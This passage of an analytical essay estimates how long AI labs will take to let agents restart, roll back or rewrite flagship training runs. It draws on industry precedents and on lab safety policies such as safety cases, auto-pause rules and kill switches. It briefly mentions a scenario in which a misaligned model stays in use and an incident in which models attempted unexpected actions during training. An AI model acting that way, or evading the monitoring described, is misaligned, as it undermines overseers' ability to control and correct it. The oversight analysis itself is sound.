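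These arguments are about the whole economy, and several of them hardly apply inside a lab. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list some of the things that delay a new capability's economic effects: companies have to build products, change how they work and deal with regulation. A lab already has the agent, and its researchers use agents every day. It doesn't need a regulator's permission to give an agent a password, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices.

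The history of electricity is a poor guide to how quickly labs would let agents control training runs. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Software already manages a lab's cluster, so giving an agent control of it would require much less rebuilding.

Only the safety argument for a lag holds up, because a lab can't test for every condition a flagship run might produce, and some faults appear only at full scale.

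Costly errors don't always slow automation, however. In the Flash Crash of 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated high-frequency trading probably played a part. New curbs, such as circuit breakers that halt trading, came afterwards. Trading firms had let software act alone, even though mistakes were very expensive, because the software would have been useless if a person had to approve each order. An agent on a flagship run is still worth having if it waits for approval. This difference is a better reason to expect a lag than the size of the possible loss.

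Even if the lag is long at first, it may shrink later. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. A lab might hold back several permissions for years and then grant them together, once a new monitoring system can catch the faults the lab was worried about.

### The case for a short lag

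The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects labs to use their agents aggressively in their own research. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, a fictional American lab uses each new model to speed up AI research. In one of the two endings, the lab keeps using a model despite evidence that it is misaligned, because a Chinese competitor is close behind.

Real research has since sped up about as quickly as the scenario expected. Thezvi puts METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. That supports the group's forecast of the pace of research, but it isn't evidence about permissions, because METR heard at Anthropic that the gains came mainly from AI assistance.

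People who expect a short lag can point out that the lab built the agent, so it can examine the training data, study the model's internal activity and replay a failure. An ordinary business, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, can do little of this.

A lab's best agent is usually its newest, which is also the one it knows least about. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for its Astra model before its own staff could use the model more widely. That evaluation adds a delay before the agent is available to work on the next training run.

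Labs can also change their own rules quickly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the policy, much of which dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

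The speed at which OpenAI changed its rules counts against the third premise, that accountability changes more slowly than models do. On September 28, OpenAI proposed requiring labs to write structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November 18, it had reported introducing such documents. It launched a new model that same week, so its rules were changing about as fast as its models.

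However, OpenAI was tightening its rules, and an agent gains control only when a lab relaxes them. Relaxing them appears to be slower. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restored only a limited way for frontier models to run code in its research clusters and assessed workloads one at a time. A month after the initial shutdown, many workloads were still waiting. OpenAI had also reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds permanently rather than for a single task.

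Those workloads had been running before the incident, and they still took weeks to return. Labs would probably take longer to let an agent control a flagship run for the first time.

### How long two other industries took

The cooling of Google's data centres is the most encouraging precedent for a short lag. In July 2016, Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that a machine-learning system had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The system recommended settings, which operators checked and applied, but they found this too much work. In August 2018, DeepMind announced that the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly, under operators' supervision.

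Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of different settings and chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits. It ruled out actions whose effects it could not predict with confidence. Separate software at the data centre checked each instruction against limits set by the operators. The operators could take over at any time, and fixed rules would then run the cooling. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, which reduced the energy savings. The savings grew from about 12% to about 30% as the system collected more data.

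The two-year lag was short partly because evidence accumulated quickly. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and passes 5,800 in about three weeks. Consecutive decisions are far from independent, because the weather and equipment change little in five minutes. But within months, operators saw the system handle a wide range of ordinary conditions.

Driverless cars took much longer. Google began its project, now called Waymo, in 2009. Within about two years, its cars had completed ten difficult 100-mile routes without the driver taking over. Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. The lag was about a decade, if those early drives count as proof of capability.

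Completing ten chosen routes probably shouldn't count as full proof, because a car that can do so may still fail in unusual traffic. Some of that decade went into making the cars better, but the developers also faced an extreme version of the problem of proof. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three a company would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars have a lower death rate.

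Waymo used trained safety drivers at first, limited its service to areas it had mapped in detail and had remote staff guide the cars in ambiguous situations. It reports that its cars have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. One accident undid years of progress at its competitor Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

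A flagship run has something in common with both precedents.

| Feature | Data-centre cooling | Driverless cars | Flagship run |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a mistake shows | Within minutes | At once, but the worst are very rare | Minutes for a crash, days or more for a silent fault |
| Can the operator undo it? | Usually | Not if someone is hurt | Usually, by a rollback |
| Who bears most of the harm | The operator | Passengers and the public | The lab |
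| Who gives permission | The operator | The company and regulators | The lab |
| Range of actions | A limited set of controls | Steering, braking and accelerating | Anything from a restart to new code |

Restarts and short rollbacks are similar to cooling in that the agent has only a few actions to choose from, the results appear quickly, and ordinary software can check each instruction first. The lag for these will probably be shorter than two years, because labs now have better models and more experience with automation than Google had in 2016.

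Changing code and data is more like driving than like running the cooling system, since the situations vary endlessly and the worst mistakes are rare. A lab needs no state permit and endangers no pedestrians, so it could move faster than the car companies did. But a fault in a training run may leave no visible sign, unlike a car crash. When the cooling system's confidence was low, control could return to the fixed rules that had previously cooled the buildings, though no such rules exist for a fault that nobody has seen before.

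### Competition and idle chips

A long lag might seem hard to sustain because labs compete fiercely. If one lab lets agents control its flagship run and finishes sooner, the others will feel pressure to do the same.

The competitive pressure to give agents control depends on how much time it would save, and for routine incidents it wouldn't save much. The three-month ByteDance job spent 97% of its time on productive training, so interruptions would take up 2.7 days of a 90-day run with the same record. A competitor whose agent halved that time would finish about 32 hours earlier. Those hours are worth roughly $8 million in chip time on the illustrative run, but they would rarely decide which lab releases its model first.

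Agents give a lab a much larger advantage in research than in controlling the flagship training run, and at Anthropic the research advantage has come mostly from agents assisting people. A lab can therefore get most of the competitive benefit of agents while a person still approves each change to the run. Competition is a strong reason to give agents more research, but a much weaker one to give them control of the run.

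This could change as agents get faster. Suppose a team needs ten days to develop an improvement to the training program and one day to approve it. Approval takes up 9% of the total time. If agents cut development to one day, approval takes up half. The lab would then be under pressure to drop approval or limit it to the riskiest changes, so the fourth premise may be true now and false in a few years.

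Idle chips are another reason to let agents act. If the illustrative run had to wait half an hour for an engineer at each unusual night-time fault, the lab would lose about $15 million a year. But it could avoid most of that loss by keeping an engineer on shift at all hours, without giving an agent any control. That takes about five engineers, who would cost $5 million a year even at $1 million each.

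A person can start responding to an alert quickly when a lab prepares for it. In the September 2026 incident that led OpenAI to pause training, a human began reviewing the alert three minutes after the monitoring software raised it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That was a security alert, though, and an engineer might take longer to start on a stalled run.

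Three minutes of the illustrative run cost $12,500. If that were all an agent could save by acting alone, its break-even rate for a three-day silent fault would be 1 in 1,440, and the lab would need about 4,300 clean trials to show that the agent's rate was lower. A responsive night shift therefore makes it harder to justify giving an agent control.

In the September incident, though, the run continued for more than two hours after the alert. The delay came from investigating and deciding, or from carrying out the decision. An agent can shorten the investigation without permission to change the run. To shorten the rest of the delay, a lab has to either train people to decide faster or let the agent decide.

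OpenAI recently accepted significant costs and delays to frontier research in order to tighten security, according to Help Net Security. The site also reports that the company's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. (Inference is the computing a model does to produce output.) OpenAI also paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. These decisions are good evidence that competitive pressure doesn't always override safety, although they followed a public attack on another company and concerned security more than the cost of outages.

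Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's restraint has limits. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, reports the company's argument that a lab holding back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI wants shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

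Kahn reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. The same weekend, OpenAI published its account of how agents were accelerating its research. A company that asks for rules to bind everyone probably doubts that it can hold back alone forever.

### Delays that safety policy imposes

So far, managers have chosen the lag. A research director who thinks 150 clean incidents are too few can change her mind after another good month. But a safety policy can make her wait even when she is satisfied and the expected savings favour the agent. The delay then lasts until the policy's conditions are met or the company changes the policy.

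OpenAI's September proposal, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is the clearest example of such a policy for training. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. The proposal argues that documentation of this kind should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

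*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the procedure. The team responsible for a run first explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Another staff member then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Finally, the case goes to senior leaders, any of whom can veto the run. They include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

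When any reviewer can veto, a policy can be much stricter than its average reviewer. If three reviewers each approve 90% of cases and decide independently, only 73% of cases pass. Real reviewers influence each other, so the true share would probably be higher, but one sceptic can still hold up a run that everyone else supports.

The proposal also makes a senior leader answerable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and includes this in the leader's performance review. That might make the leader less willing to let an agent take risks on the training run, especially if the review gives little credit for time saved.

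However, the proposal mainly concerns the model being trained, not an agent that operates the run. The safety case has to show that the new model is unlikely to escape its sandbox or learn harmful behaviour. An agent that restarts failed jobs on the cluster is an existing model deployed inside the company, and the Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. A run could therefore have an approved safety case that doesn't settle whether an agent may roll the run back.

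Other rules more directly affect the agent that would operate the run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow its releases. A new model would have to pass the review for internal deployment before it could help operate the next flagship run. OpenAI could then use the model for practical work, but would still have to decide what it may change.

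The September guidelines also recommend a new task for agents, finding and repairing faulty reinforcement learning environments. People would also review the data and check its quality. An agent that repairs an environment changes what the next model learns, so OpenAI evidently doesn't want to keep agents away from training material altogether.

Under the guidelines, software would also pause a training job automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. OpenAI is willing to let a fixed rule pause an expensive run without a person's approval if the model might otherwise escape. The rule can only pause the job, so the company knows in advance what the rule will do.

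A lab that lets an agent act alone needs records that the agent can't alter and a reliable way to stop it. OpenAI is building both for other reasons, and they could eventually shorten the lag. Its new "Control Room" can stop a research workload's model output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a project has no shutdown method of its own. The control can stop an agent from making further changes, but engineers would still have to reverse those the agent had already made.

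OpenAI wrote these policies and can rewrite them, so they delay adoption only as long as the company remains committed to them. A law or a binding agreement among labs would be harder to relax when a competitor gets ahead.

### How long each level of control might take

The lag is likely to be short for most of the six levels of control and very long for the last. In the estimates below, the lag starts when an agent has shown that it can do the task. The estimates are based on the trial counts and the two precedents, and they are rough guesses because no lab has published the dates needed to test them.

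| What the agent may do | What the lab has to establish | Likely lag |
|---|---|---|
| Observe and diagnose | Read-only access works | None to a few weeks |
| Propose a remedy | The advice is worth an engineer's time | A few weeks |
| Act with approval | The agent has its own credentials and can't approve itself | One to three months |
| Restart or roll back within fixed limits | The checkpoints are safe, and the agent has about 63 clean trials | Two months to a year |
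| Change the learning rate within fixed limits | Someone or something will notice harm quickly | One to three years |
| Change code or data freely | Silent faults are rare, and the agent's aims are sound | Three years or more, perhaps indefinitely |

The first two rows seem to match current practice. OpenAI's researchers use agents to monitor runs and to find out why experiments fail, and a wrong diagnosis does little harm if an engineer checks it.

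The estimate for restarts and rollbacks starts at two months because 63 trials would take that long at one a day. An agent would need longer if it met fewer unusual faults or if its lab insisted on watching it through an entire flagship run. Some labs may already have passed this point without announcing it.

How long the lab waits before letting an agent change the learning rate depends on how quickly it can detect silent faults. If it can find every one within a day, it needs 144 clean trials instead of 430, which would take about five months at one a day. The agent might then get this permission while it is still in use. Without better detection, the lab would have to rely partly on the records of earlier models, and the estimate of one to three years allows for that.

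Freedom to change code or data takes longest because more trials may not solve two problems. The lab can't put an upper limit on the damage from an undetected fault, and a clean record is weak evidence of what an agent would do where nobody could catch it. Three years is a little longer than the 31 months that METR's trend would imply between 50% and 99% success on tasks of the same length. A lab might also decide never to allow this level, since approving changes in batches takes an engineer little time compared with what is at stake.

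The lag may not have started yet for this last level, because agents still can't do the core work of training by themselves, according to METR's review as quoted by ETV Bharat. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that "can work under human supervision" by March 2028. If agents showed by then that they could safely rewrite a flagship run's training program, a three-year lag would last until 2031.

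The three-year estimate is uncertain because AI could change a great deal in that time. If research is close to full automation by the end of 2027, as Benjamin Todd's extrapolation suggests, agents might build the monitoring and realistic tests that labs now lack, which would make the lag shorter than three years. A serious accident would lengthen the lag. If an agent ruined one lab's flagship run, the other labs would probably take back permissions that their own agents had used for months without trouble.
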